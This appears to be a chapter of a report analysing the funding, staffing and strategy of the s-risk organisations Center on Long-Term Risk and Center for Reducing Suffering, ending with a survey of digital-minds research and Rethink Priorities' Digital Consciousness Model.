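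CLR had therefore renewed the guidelines without completing the full review it had planned. The annual report does not assess what the guidelines had achieved or prevented. It commits CLR to them until "at least" the end of 2022, so it does not show whether they still apply. It does show that CLR consulted a major funder before deciding how its researchers should write. Its account of the decision does not mention critics such as Knutsson, who had the most to say about the guidelines' drawbacks.

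A proper review would have been difficult. CLR could count the workshops, grants and new contacts that followed the agreement, though some might have come without it. Finding out which essays people had decided not to write would have been much harder. An anonymous survey of researchers whom EAF had employed or funded could have given some idea, at very little cost compared with the grant.

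## The Center on Long-Term Risk: working inside the community

The writing guidelines were part of a broader plan. EAF wanted to make s-risk reduction a well-established priority among longtermists, mainly because it needed to recruit from that group. Its research agenda drew on computer science, economics, political science and philosophy, so it was looking for researchers who could work across these subjects and who worried about the worst futures. Few university economists, for example, want to spend a year studying threats between AI systems. Longtermists came from many disciplines, understood why someone might put s-risks first, and partly agreed.

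EAF's limits as an employer pushed it in the same direction. In its plans for 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation (2018) admitted that universities, AI companies and other effective altruist organisations were often excellent places to do this research, and that it couldn't yet offer one itself. It therefore decided to act as a network, advising researchers and helping with their administration wherever they worked. When a reader asked how its research differed from that of other groups concerned with the long-term future, EAF cited its philosophical focus, which in practice meant conflict involving AI systems.

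This is a good argument for recruiting among longtermists, but it doesn't show that s-risk researchers also need longtermists' funding or approval. A separate field could have recruited longtermists too, though probably with less success if its members never met the people they hoped to hire.

### From Berlin to London

In 2019 EAF moved its headquarters from Berlin to Primrose Hill in London, with a team of six. It expected to attract and keep staff more easily there, and to work with researchers in London and Oxford. Its 2019 budget was $925,000 for the equivalent of 12 full-time employees, or about $77,000 each. That figure rose to about $134,000 in the 2020 budget, an increase EAF attributed to London's cost of living and the loss of its free office space in Berlin.

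In 2020, "Center on Long-Term Risk" replaced the names of both EAF and the Foundational Research Institute, although EAF kept its old name for legal purposes. EAF had come to think that "Foundational Research Institute" sounded too grandiose for the institute's work, and people had complained about the name unprompted. EAF also expected the British public to confuse the Effective Altruism Foundation with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

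CLR registered as a British charity in July 2021 and took over the work from EAF around the end of that year. EAF continued to collect donations for CLR and ceased operations in 2025. CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* (2023) describes the charity as only "loosely associated" with effective altruism. Its existing trustees elect new ones. The board at the end of 2023 included Max Daniel, who gave the 2017 talk on s-risks; Jonas Vollmer and Stefan Torges, both former directors of EAF; and Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering. CLR therefore works inside the larger community, but people with a long record in s-risk research control it.

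### The 2019 workshops

EAF ran three research workshops in the year of the move. Junior researchers met for two days in Berlin in March, and junior and more experienced researchers met for three days near London in November. The most ambitious event, "Preventing disvalue from AI", lasted two and a half days in the San Francisco Bay Area in May. It drew 21 researchers in AI safety and AI strategy, including staff of the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. This was probably the retreat Beckstead had invited people to.

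Participants in the May workshop gave its content 4.3 out of 5 and its logistics 4.5. They also estimated how valuable the event was compared with what they would have done otherwise, and the average answer was about four times as valuable. EAF used a weighted geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very enthusiastic answers. (If three people answer 1, 4 and 16, the ordinary average is 7 and the unweighted geometric mean is 4.)

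These are the organiser's own figures, from guests who had chosen to come, and they measure satisfaction rather than later research. EAF said the workshops had improved its research agenda and informed some participants' future work, but it did not name the participants or the work. The guest list is better evidence than the scores because it shows that staff of institutions that had rarely worked with EAF were willing to spend two and a half days on its questions.

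### Income, spending and the shortfall

The income and spending figures in the table come from *Financial history Center on Long-Term Risk*, published by the Charity Commission for England and Wales. The employee numbers come from the directory entry *Center on Long-Term Risk*.

| Period | Income | Spending | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to December 2022 | £3.38 million | £1.72 million | 15 |
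| 2023 | £3.04 million | £2.01 million | 13 |
| 2024 | £2.31 million | £2.36 million | 17 |

CLR grew in 2023, from 9 to 12.7 full-time-equivalent employees. The table appears to show a drop from 15 to 13 because the first figure is a headcount and the second adjusts for part-time work.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had expected a much worse year. In its review of 2022, it announced a funding shortfall "due to recent events". It cut its planned 2023 budget by 30 per cent and some staff took voluntary pay cuts, leaving it with enough money for six months. CLR asked donors for at least $750,000 to extend this to nine months. Its main goal was $2.17 million, which would fund it for a year and reverse some of the cuts.

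Much of the savings came from staff costs. CLR cut its planned spending on gross salaries from £1.07 million in *CLR Budget 2022* to £718,000 in *CLR Budget 2023*. It also cut planned pension contributions from about £80,000 to £6,000, and one of its travel budgets from £68,000 to £12,500.

CLR did not say which recent events it meant, but the most likely is the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had become major donors to effective altruism. One reader of the appeal assumed that CLR had lost a big donor. If FTX was the cause, directly or through someone else's losses, the shortfall resulted from depending on a movement whose donors can all lose money at once. But a separate field with one rich backer could have had the same problem.

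The first accounts seem to contradict the appeal, since CLR's income exceeded its spending by £1.65 million. Part of the explanation is that CLR put about £567,000 into improving its office, according to its *Annual report and financial statements* (2022). Accountants spread such a cost over several years, so most of it did not yet count as spending, but CLR could no longer use the money for salaries. It had £914,000 in the bank at the end of 2022.

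CLR later gave notice to end the lease at the end of 2024, so it had to write off the improvements early. Rent, maintenance and these write-offs came to about £721,000 in 2023, or 36 per cent of all spending. Being in London may have helped with recruitment, but this particular office was expensive.

The emergency did not last. CLR received about £1 million more in 2023 than it had budgeted for, and its bank balance more than doubled to £2.07 million. *CLR Budget 2024* set out two budgets for 2024, one of £2.26 million and one of £2.97 million. Actual spending was much closer to the lower one, and CLR ran a deficit of about £45,000.

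### Who paid for the work

EAF relied on very few donors for 80 per cent of its funding in 2018, and said it wanted more donors. CLR's later accounts give some indication of whether it succeeded, because British charities must report money from "related parties", which include trustees and closely connected organisations. CLR received £2.73 million from related parties in the period to December 2022, 81 per cent of its income, and £1.63 million in 2023, or 54 per cent.

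The accounts do not list these parties individually, but they do name EAF and Polaris Ventures as affiliated organisations that funded CLR. Polaris was a Swiss non-profit whose grantmaking CLR had advised. It was apparently later renamed Macroscopic Ventures, a funder that also prioritises reducing suffering. As of October 2026, CLR names four institutional donors: Macroscopic Ventures, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund are major supporters of work on existential risk.

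CLR gives no amounts for these donors, so we can only set a rough ceiling on how much came from the existential-risk funders. If they were not related parties, their direct grants were part of the remaining income, and so made up at most 19 per cent of CLR's income in the first period (about £640,000) and 46 per cent in 2023 (£1.41 million). The true shares were probably lower, since the remainder also includes other donors. But EAF may have passed on some existential-risk money too. Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant, for example, went to EAF.

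Small donors are hard to count for the same reason. The 2023 accounts record £8,904 in donations and £3.02 million in grants, but the grants may include gifts that individuals made to EAF for CLR's benefit.

Donors close to CLR probably paid for most of its work until 2022 and about half of it in 2023. Money from everyone else more than doubled between the two periods, even though the second was shorter. CLR had said during the shortfall that it would seek a grant from a large institutional funder. Based on these figures, the wider community seems to have helped CLR recover, but they are not evidence that it owed its existence to existential-risk funders.

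The Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* lists $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, with the investor Jaan Tallinn as the source. This is the only recent grant with a published amount, and it equals about 7 per cent of the lower 2024 budget of $2.86 million given in the dollar version of *CLR Budget 2024*.

This mix of donors gives existential-risk funders less power over CLR than Open Philanthropy had in 2020, when its grant could cover about half of EAF's budget. It also leaves CLR dependent on a few friendly donors. If Macroscopic Ventures withdrew, CLR would probably have to replace much of its income, and the existential-risk funders would be the obvious people to ask.

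### Staff who came and went

CLR trains people through a summer fellowship, in which they spend about two months on a research project with an experienced mentor. In its review of 2022, CLR called the programme a springboard for junior researchers who had moved on to other longtermist organisations, including the AI safety groups Alignment Research Center and Redwood Research, the research group Rethink Priorities and the grant adviser Longview Philanthropy. CLR had not assessed how much difference the fellowship made to their careers. These moves benefit the existential-risk community, but the benefit to s-risk research, a field with fewer than 50 people, is less clear because fellows who take jobs elsewhere may not keep working on s-risks.

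Senior staff have moved in the same direction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led research projects at CLR, left for OpenAI in 2022. He said that he was mostly forecasting AI progress, which is easier to do inside an AI company, and that he had been very happy at CLR. He continued some joint projects with his former colleagues and kept mentoring fellows.

Mia Taylor's career shows both sides of working inside the longtermist community. She was a CLR summer fellow in 2022, joined its research group on conflict, and became research director in early 2025, after Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January. She led CLR with Tristan Cook, the managing director. In August she left for Forethought, another longtermist research organisation. CLR said she had concluded that she could do more good working on other longtermist priorities, but meant to stay in touch with the s-risk community and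 look for chances to contribute. Cook stayed on as managing director, and Niels Warncke took charge of the empirical research.

A more isolated field might have kept Taylor longer, because she would have had fewer attractive places to go, but it might also never have recruited her. We don't have enough cases to say which effect is larger. CLR lost an executive director and a research director within eight months, which is hard for a group of its size to manage.

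CLR's caution about publicity also limits recruitment. In 2022 it described its community's growth as modest and said it had few ways of reaching people because it is careful about how it communicates s-risks. It had been in contact with more than 150 people who might contribute, and thought five to ten of them could become really valuable. CLR thinks that drawing attention to s-risks could itself be harmful, so it leaves much of its research unpublished. An independent organisation with the same worry would have the same difficulty, so we shouldn't attribute all of CLR's caution to its funders or guidelines.

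### Working through AI safety institutions

By the end of 2024, CLR had a more specific argument for staying close to the mainstream. Its *2025 Plans* says that many promising technical ways to reduce s-risks depend on the AI safety community, the leading AI companies and AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test advanced AI. CLR made developing expertise and working relationships with these groups its main focus for 2025.

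The reasoning behind this is easy to infer. If the danger lies in how advanced AI systems behave, the remedy will often be a change in how AI companies train, test or deploy them. A charity in London cannot make that change itself, and the companies are more likely to listen to researchers whose work they know, or to an institute that tests their models. CLR therefore needs a reputation in AI safety before it can expect anyone to act on its advice about s-risks.

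Membership of the community had not by itself given CLR that reputation. In 2022 its researchers published a series of articles on the Alignment Forum about when technical work could reduce conflict between AI systems, but CLR admitted that the series received little engagement. Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a testimonial for CLR's fundraising appeal that year. He was glad that somebody was doing CLR's job and thought that it occasionally made small amounts of progress, but he would have endorsed it more strongly if it had spent less effort on what he saw as dead ends. CLR deserves credit for candour in printing this comment, which gives a fair idea of how far it still had to go.

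For 2025, CLR planned to put most of its research effort into language-model experiments that outsiders could easily understand and judge. It considered three subjects: how models develop different characters, how they behave in long interactions with one another, and how AI assistants might help with strategic research. It would choose based on tractability, fit with the team, and opportunities for collaboration. CLR hoped to be known as a leader in one area by the end of the year. It settled on model personas, the stable patterns of character that language models display.

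CLR accepted a tradeoff, because the topic that attracts the most attention may not be the one that reduces s-risks the most. Suppose work on a neglected topic would reduce s-risks by 3 units and work on a popular one by 1. The popular topic would also build CLR's reputation, making AI companies more likely to later adopt a proposal that would reduce s-risks by another 20 units. If the chance of adoption rises by 15 percentage points, the popular topic is worth 1 + 0.15 × 20 = 4 units, and CLR should choose it. If the chance rises by only 5 points, the popular topic is worth 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units, and CLR should choose the neglected one. These numbers are invented, but the strategy depends on whether respect for CLR's experiments carries over to its less familiar ideas.

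The strategy did win attention. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reported large interest in its work on personas, with follow-up research by OpenAI, Anthropic and others. There is less evidence that this interest extends to CLR's work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how AI systems bargain that leave no party worse off. CLR had begun drafting proposals on them for AI companies, and it held a workshop on them in February 2026. According to CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), outside participants said that the underlying concepts needed more clarification and that CLR should test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. CLR built this advice into a new research agenda in April, but the update does not report that any company has adopted a proposal.

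The argument also supports only partial membership of the existential-risk community. It gives s-risk researchers a reason to attend the same conferences as AI safety researchers, publish where those researchers will read their work, and collaborate with them on experiments, but not to take money from the same foundations or avoid saying that the future may be bad. An independently funded group could follow the same strategy if AI safety researchers were willing to work with it, but in 2019 EAF feared that they might not be.

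### Cutbacks in 2025 and the target for 2026

The departures hurt community building most. In 2022, CLR held two introductory courses with seven participants each and a retreat with 33. In 2023, it taught 24 people in an introductory course and hosted ten summer fellows, and late that year it hired a community manager. In 2025, CLR kept the summer fellowship, its career advice and a foundations course but gave broader activities lower priority. It accepted only four fellows, despite a record number of applications. CLR attributed the general cutback to staff leaving in 2024 and 2025, but said it had deliberately kept the fellowship small to maintain standards and mentor each fellow well. CLR had already planned only selected activities for 2025, so the cutback was also partly a matter of priorities.

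In December 2025, CLR asked for $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget and keep a year's expenses in reserve. It wanted to hire one to three researchers for experiments, another researcher for its work on when and how to intervene against s-risks, and a coordinator to rebuild the community programme. The money would also pay for computing.

CLR did not report whether it reached the target in its summer update or on its October 2026 transparency page. Vili Kohonen joined the empirical team in June, but Daniel Tan, whom CLR had hired from the 2025 fellowship, has been on sabbatical since May with Arcadia Impact's alignment team and may stay there permanently. CLR said that very limited capacity was holding back its research on safe Pareto improvements, and it did not mention a new coordinator in the update. Any of this could result from a lack of money, suitable candidates, or both. In a comment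 on the Effective Altruism Forum, CLR called talent and funding important constraints on s-risk work, and said that a donor who gave around $100,000 a year could make a big difference.

CLR has resumed some of its community work in a different form. It took on eight summer fellows in June 2026, six of them to study model personas. Its staff also supervised 15 people through SPAR, a mentoring programme. For August, CLR planned a four-week online course on safe Pareto improvements, partly to find people to hire. It also began to appoint research affiliates, who work on their own ideas about s-risks, including ones outside CLR's present agendas. Their work may help preserve less fashionable questions while most of CLR's staff and fellows work on subjects that already interest the AI safety community.

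## The Center for Reducing Suffering: a separate organisation with its own donors

Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) in 2020, when EAF was moving from public moral advocacy towards research on AI. CRS set out both to argue for suffering-focused ethics and to study suffering risks. Baumann had first encountered the arguments for putting suffering first among the German-speaking effective altruists around EAF and FRI. Vinding published a long defence of this view, *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, in the year CRS was founded.

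The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Strategic Plan* gives three reasons for a new organisation. Society cares too little about beings without political power, such as farmed animals and future generations. People who try to improve the far future get almost no feedback on whether they succeeded. And most far-future researchers study existential risk or AI safety. CRS named Tomasik's essays, Baumann's website and some of CLR's work as exceptions.

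CLR already had far more money and staff, but it specialised in conflict between AI systems, which left animals, politics and the moral arguments largely to people writing on their own websites. CRS's 2025 list of ways that s-risks might arise shows the range of its interests: conflict between AI systems, the mistreatment of sentient artificial beings, a world dictatorship with advanced surveillance, extremist beliefs that take hold in powerful institutions or AI systems, torturers with new technology, and the spread of factory farms or wild-animal suffering into space.

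### Open-ended research

CRS researches suffering-focused ethics, s-risks, and which causes deserve priority. It hopes to start a project across many academic disciplines, whether or not its own staff do most of the work. It plans to offer the results to the effective altruism and animal advocacy movements and hopes they will adopt some of its proposals as priorities. It also wants to build a stable community of people who know the subject, so that those who work on suffering decades from now start from a better position. CRS compares this to patient philanthropy, in which donors invest money now to spend it later. An interactive chart of the whole plan, last updated in December 2025, shows how confident CRS is in each step and what the step assumes.

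CRS also says it is uncertain whether, when and in what form powerful AI will emerge, and it avoids concentrating on particular scenarios such as a rapid takeover by a single system. In support of this approach, its *About us* page cites a psychological study in which people had to make predictions from two competing hypotheses. They tended to ignore the less plausible one completely, even though they agreed that it deserved some weight.

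Such a mistake could lead someone to choose a worse project. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the main danger is war between AI systems and a 30 per cent chance that it is cruel dictators. A project on AI war would prevent 10 units of suffering if AI war is the main danger, and a project on dictators would prevent 30 units if dictators are. The expected values are 0.7 × 10 = 7 and 0.3 × 30 = 9, so the project on dictators is better, but someone who thinks only about the more likely danger will choose the project on AI war.

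The argument is sound for a whole field but less convincing for a group the size of CRS, which can't build much expertise in any one area if it works on all of them. Patience has a similar drawback, because if a few companies decide in the next several years how the most powerful AI systems behave, a community preparing for the coming decades will be too late to influence them.

In his Q&A, Baumann was open to changing his own priorities. He said he had written a document on whether to focus on the worst possible futures or on more likely, less terrible ones, and had reached no clear conclusion. He might stop treating s-risks as a top priority if he found that they were too unlikely, or that they were too far off for anyone to influence now. A commenter said that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is enthusiastic about some of the work but thinks s-risks are less tractable than AI alignment.

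It would be hard to tell whether the plan is working. Baumann said that if CRS succeeded beyond expectations, many more thoughtful people would be concerned about s-risks after ten years, and s-risk research would have spread to academia or other social movements. A commenter replied that CLR or somebody else could bring this about without CRS's help. Baumann admitted that CRS had no procedure for measuring its impact. The commenter suggested starting with a small survey on the quality of CRS's work, which would have taken little effort but would not have separated CRS's influence from CLR's.

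### Books, courses and the case for the ethics

CRS mostly produces writing, and its books are free. Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* introduces s-risks. Vinding's *Reasoned Politics* (2022) argues that people should consider their values separately from their factual beliefs, then works out what a concern for suffering implies for politics. His *Compassionate Purpose* (2026) mixes ethics with self-help for people who find the work distressing. Teo Ajantaival, whom CRS hired in 2021, has written a series on "minimalist" theories of value, according to which there are bad things but no independent good things that could make up for them.

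Some of these views are much stronger than the claim that suffering matters more than happiness. Baumann and Vinding both said in a Facebook poll that no amount of extreme happiness could compensate for a day of drowning in lava. No finite N-ratio can express this judgement. A reader of Baumann's Q&A found the judgement very strange because people constantly accept some suffering for pleasure, such as by drinking when they know they will have a hangover.

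Baumann answered that the poll was only about a trade within his own life, and that he would probably have answered differently about one minute in lava. He also said that people can prioritise s-risks without such a view, because giving suffering a high but finite weight can be enough. Another reply was that we can learn little from a hangover about suffering so bad that the person can neither bear it nor consent to it. This addresses the hangover but leaves open where the threshold lies between a minute and a day.

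The view may be less eccentric than the reader thought. A commenter cited a small online survey in which Tomasik offered people extra years of happy, youthful life in return for one minute in flames. More than 40 per cent refused any number of years. The sample was not representative, as the commenter said, and people may find it hard to imagine either the burning or the extra years.

CRS started teaching in 2024 with a six-week online fellowship that required two to four hours a week. The Center for Reducing Suffering (2024) described the curriculum as broader than that of CLR's course, which concentrated on sources of s-risk such as AI conflict and malevolent actors. A second round began in February 2026, with sessions on AI, institutional change and careers. CRS also invited applications until June 2026 for a course on suffering-focused ethics that covers the strongest objections to that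 view.

### Finances

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) gets all of its money from individual donors. The figures below come from its *2021 year in review and our plans for 2022* (2022), its financial report for 2023, and its *2024 Financial Report* (2024).

| Period | Balance at start | Donations | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £5,062 | £77,803 | £81,477 |
| 2023 | £68,971 | £102,550 | £110,760 |
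| January to October 2024 | £60,760 | about £86,800 | £89,939 |

The 2024 report repeats the previous year's income, apparently by mistake, so the donation figure in the last row is an estimate. CRS had £57,646 left after spending £89,939. If it began the year with the £60,760 carried over from 2023, it must have received about £86,800.

CRS ended 2021 with £1,388, enough to cover about six days at that year's rate of spending. It expected to have roughly twice as much money in 2022, and it started 2023 with a much safer balance. Salaries, including four paid internships, made up 96 per cent of its spending in 2021, and salaries made up 90 per cent in 2023. CLR spent about eighteen times as much as CRS in 2023.

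The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) has not found it easy to raise more money. Its *Year in Review 2023* (2023) reported donations of £94,870 up to October and asked for a further $100,000. Donations for the full year were only about £7,700 above the October figure, so either most of the response came after New Year or the appeal fell well short.

The team grew from three to seven people towards the end of 2025. In a fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) said it usually had an annual budget of about $125,000, held $75,000 in reserves, and expected to need at least $200,000 in 2026. A reader asked how seven people could live on a budget that would pay for one person at some organisations. A co-founder replied that many of them work part-time, so the team is equivalent to about five full-time staff. He added that pay is moderate and that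 he doesn't need a regular salary himself.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) set a target of $200,000 for 2026. Half of that would let CRS keep its key staff and continue its core research and outreach. The full amount would support the equivalent of three full-time employees, a larger fellowship, more in-person events, and better operations and research support.

CRS says on its transparency page that donations do not influence its aims. It has no large institutional funder, which gives the statement some credibility. But its financial reports give only total donations, so outsiders can't tell whether hundreds of people give similar amounts or one person pays for most of the work. If one person does, CRS would be as exposed to a single donor as EAF was in 2020.

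Its funding may also become less distinctive. CRS said in the same appeal that it was exploring applying for external funding, but did not name a funder. Baumann had said in 2020 that s-risk work was short of money because Open Philanthropy, the biggest grantmaker in effective altruism, did not focus on it. Few other institutions fund this kind of research, so CRS might well apply to the same ones as CLR.

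### Separate from whom?

CRS has its own money and chooses its own subjects, but it shares people with CLR. According to the Charity Commission's *Trustees CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*, Baumann became a CLR trustee on 1 December 2021. The register still listed him after CLR filed its 2024 accounts in October 2025. Trustees are responsible for controlling a charity's work and management, so Baumann, a founder of CRS, also helps govern CLR, the larger organisation. Winston Oswald-Drummond, whom CRS hired for operations and outreach in 2021, later became CLR's community manager.

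The two organisations also send each other students. CRS hoped that graduates of its first fellowship would be better prepared for the one run by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). In the *CLR Fundamentals Program*, an online course planned for autumn 2026, CLR recommends the CRS fellowship to people interested in s-risks outside CLR's priorities. This division of labour is sensible for a field with so few teachers, and neither organisation has to give up anything for it.

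CRS recruits where existential-risk organisations do, and the larger community has evidently not shunned it. It asked applicants for its first fellowship to be familiar with the core ideas of effective altruism, and it advertised the second on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety. It attended effective altruism conferences in London and Boston in 2023. 80,000 Hours added Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst* to its page on s-risks, and he discussed it on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk.

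CRS's other allies are in the animal movement. Alistair Stewart, who runs its fundraising and partnerships, worked full-time in animal activism. In 2025 he helped organise a London conference on AI, animals and digital minds with Sentient Futures, which runs joint projects with CRS. CRS can therefore draw on a second community, which CLR's strategy of working through AI safety institutions does not provide. CRS is still much closer to a separate organisation in the same movement than to an independent field.

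### The study of malevolent actors

Baumann wrote his highest-voted post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020), with David Althaus of CLR. They argued that leaders with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits had caused some of the worst catastrophes in history, and feared that such people could do far greater and more lasting harm with advanced technology. A sadist who controlled powerful AI might be impossible to remove, and might cause suffering for its own sake.

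Althaus and Baumann proposed research on tests for these traits that a clever and dishonest person could not cheat. Institutions could use the tests to screen candidates for very powerful positions. They also considered how future genetic technology might make such traits rarer, and warned that such interventions could have terrible unintended effects.

The argument suits an audience with mixed values because people can accept it without believing that suffering matters more than happiness. Someone who cares only about extinction has reason to worry about a reckless tyrant with nuclear weapons, and someone who cares about lost potential has reason to worry about a tyrant who never loses power. The proposals are harder to agree on, since a test accurate enough to exclude dangerous candidates would also give great power to whoever runs it.

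One commenter in Baumann's Q&A was preparing a grant proposal on the post's topic with colleagues in Australia and asked to talk to both authors. When the Center on Long-Term Risk announced its second introductory fellowship, it named malevolent actors and AI conflict as the sources of s-risk it considered most important. Its syllabus for autumn 2026 still includes "malevolent or fanatical actors".

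This is good evidence that the idea lasted, but most of it comes from CLR, where one of the authors worked. The votes came from effective altruists in general and do not show that organisations working on extinction changed their research. CRS cites the study as an example of how others might take up CRS's suggestions, but claims only part of the credit. Since the authors came from both organisations, the study is better evidence of collaboration between s-risk researchers than of CRS's independence.

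### Aims that people with different values can share

Ajantaival takes the search for agreement further in *Addressing Challenges for S-Risk Reduction*, an essay CRS published in 2025. He argues for "positive common-ground proxies", which are constructive aims that people with different values can share and that stand in for the more remote goal of preventing astronomical suffering. A campaigner can then ask people to help build something they already want, without first persuading them to think about the worst things that could happen.

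In 2020, Baumann described a good outcome as a society with some moral concern for all sentient beings and stable ways of reaching compromises between different values. His example of a compromise was cultivated meat, which could spare animals while people go on eating meat. CRS has a further reason to want cooperation, since escalating conflict is itself a plausible cause of very bad futures.

Progress on a proxy does not always bring progress on the real goal. A society might become kinder to animals and still do nothing to prevent a war between AI systems. Baumann himself warned that people who want to reduce suffering should perhaps not spend much time imagining the best outcomes. Suppose that the worst future contains 1,000,000 units of suffering, a typical one 100 and the best one none. Turning a typical future into the best one would prevent 100 units, but shifting a probability of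 0.001 from the worst future to a typical one would reduce expected suffering by about 1,000. Shared aims should therefore be judged by how much they reduce the chance of the worst futures, and their popularity is a poor guide to this.

Open Philanthropy wanted its 2019 grant to encourage a similar emphasis on shared objectives. CRS took the same position while funded by individual donations, which weakens the suspicion that s-risk researchers talk about common ground only because large funders want them to.

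### What CRS can publish and whom it can reach

CRS's freedom is clearest in its work with Simon Knutsson, who had ended his affiliation with FRI over the writing guidelines. In 2023, CRS published his essay setting out his moral view, including his belief that there is no positive value. He now works part-time on texts for its website and comments on texts by its staff, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Team* page. Because CRS takes no money from EAF or CLR, he is free of the guidelines as he understood them.

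CRS has used this freedom with some care. It publicly commits to cooperation and to avoiding efforts that could do more harm than good. One of Ajantaival's essays defends minimalist views against the objection that they would recommend absurd acts. CRS therefore answers the worry about dangerous conclusions with argument, whereas EAF preferred caution. Knutsson, Tomasik and Vinding had all published their views before CRS existed. CRS added pay, colleagues and a larger audience, but its small budget limits all three.

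CRS has less technical expertise. Baumann did research on cooperative AI at University College London, but the rest of the team come mainly from philosophy, activism, communications and operations. CRS's yearly reviews for 2021 and 2023 mention no work with AI companies, and its plan names the effective altruism and animal advocacy movements as the audiences for its results. CLR, by contrast, had DeepMind and OpenAI staff at a workshop as early as 2019.

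Independence explains only part of this difference. CLR's predecessor had a seven-year head start and wealthy donors who shared its values, and CLR chose to run experiments on language models. A separate organisation with £2 million a year could have hired people to do the same. CRS would reply that others can do the research it cannot. That is reasonable, but CRS then depends on groups with technical staff, most obviously CLR, whenever one of its ideas requires a change in how companies train their models.

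## Research on digital minds: a shared concern that took its own path

S-risk writers have long worried that artificial minds might suffer in vast numbers. This worry has already changed how an AI company tests and deploys its models, although neither CLR nor CRS led the work. Researchers now mostly call the subject digital minds (AI systems or simulated brains that may have experiences) or AI welfare (how well or badly things go for such systems).

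Brian Tomasik, whose website started s-risk research, wrote a 2014 paper on reinforcement learning, which trains programs with rewards and penalties. He argued that these programs already had a very small but nonzero ethical importance, which could grow as industry used more of them. FRI took up this concern, and Daniel warned in a 2017 talk about sentient AI whose suffering nobody notices.

When a reader of EAF's plans for 2020 asked whether its s-risks mostly required artificial sentience to reach an astronomical scale, EAF said yes, but its research agenda was about conflict between AI systems. Digital minds appeared only in a list of subjects that EAF considered very important but outside the agenda's scope, including whether and how to advocate rights for digital minds, how to govern them, and whether artificial consciousness is possible and morally relevant. EAF explained that it found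 future technology hard to picture in detail and preferred measures that might help in many scenarios, such as research on peaceful bargaining. This was a reasonable choice for a small group, but it left the question of sentience largely to others.

### The field in 2025 and 2026

The review *Digital Minds in 2025* (Caviola, Saad and Millership, 2026) describes digital minds as a niche topic that researchers, AI developers and donors had begun to take seriously. Most of the experts Caviola and Saad had surveyed gave at least a 4.5 per cent chance that conscious AI existed in 2025, and at least a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2050. The table draws on that review, a mid-2026 newsletter by Will, Mitch and colleagues, and the Sentience Institute's account of its own work.

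| Group | Recent work |
|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | A model for estimating whether AI systems are conscious |
| Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, New York University | Research on moral and legal status; a summit with about 80 participants in April 2026 |
| Eleos AI | Outside welfare reviews of Anthropic's models; an annual conference in Berkeley |
| Cambridge Digital Minds | An online course and research on governance |
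| Reciprocal Research | Experiments on AI consciousness |
| Sentience Institute | Repeated surveys of what the public thinks about sentient AI |

Existential-risk organisations have also taken up this research. The Center for AI Safety, which organised a well-known statement on extinction risk in 2023, has published an index of "functional wellbeing". It measures whether models behave as though some things were good or bad for them, without assuming that they feel anything. Kindness and creative work raised the scores, and berating the models lowered them. Jeff Sebo, who directs the New York centre, called the study rigorous but said the models might only be playing the part of a helpful assistant.

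### How the Digital Consciousness Model works

Rethink Priorities, a research group founded in 2018, wanted a way to weigh evidence about AI consciousness while experts still disagree about what consciousness is. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) count a system as conscious if it has subjective experience, meaning there is something it is like to be that system.

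Their model uses 13 "stances", or views about what indicates consciousness. Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, in which the indicator is a central store that broadcasts information to many specialised processes. Others are informal, such as the view that a system is more likely to be conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person.

Each stance treats some of 20 general features, such as attention or self-modelling, as evidence. Researchers cannot observe most of these directly, so they infer them from 206 more concrete indicators, usually through narrower subfeatures. The indicators include whether the system consists mainly of carbon-based molecules and how well it solves a set of visual puzzles.

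Experts estimated how likely each system was to have each indicator, except where the answer was obvious. The researchers then ran the model many times, switching indicators on and off to match those estimates, so an indicator rated 70 per cent likely would be on in about 70 runs out of 100.

Every system starts with a 1 in 6 probability of being conscious, whether it is a human, a chicken or a chatbot. How far a feature moves this figure depends on two ratings. "Support" expresses how much more common the feature is in conscious systems than in others, and "demandingness" how rare it is in systems that are not conscious. Suppose a stance gives two features the same rating of strong support, but considers one strongly demanding and the other strongly undemanding. The published conversion rules then give these results for each feature on its own:

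| | Strongly demanding feature | Strongly undemanding feature |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a non-conscious system has it | 11% | 89% |
| Chance that a conscious system has it | 75% | 98% |
| Probability of consciousness if the system has it | 57% | 18% |
| Probability of consciousness if the system lacks it | 5% | 3% |

In the first column, finding the feature multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 5 by 0.75/0.111, or 6.75, giving odds of 1.35 to 1, a probability of 57 per cent. Finding the undemanding feature hardly changes the odds, because nearly everything has it, but its absence counts heavily against consciousness.

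The researchers work through all the relevant features for each stance and then average the 13 results, giving more weight to the stances that experts found more plausible in a pilot study. They approached about 30 people for that study.

The combined evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively. It counted much more heavily against consciousness in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and strongly in favour of it in chickens. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a related framework, points out that language models were much more likely to be conscious according to stances focused on cognition than according to stances focused on biology. More testing will not remove that disagreement unless researchers also learn which stances to believe.

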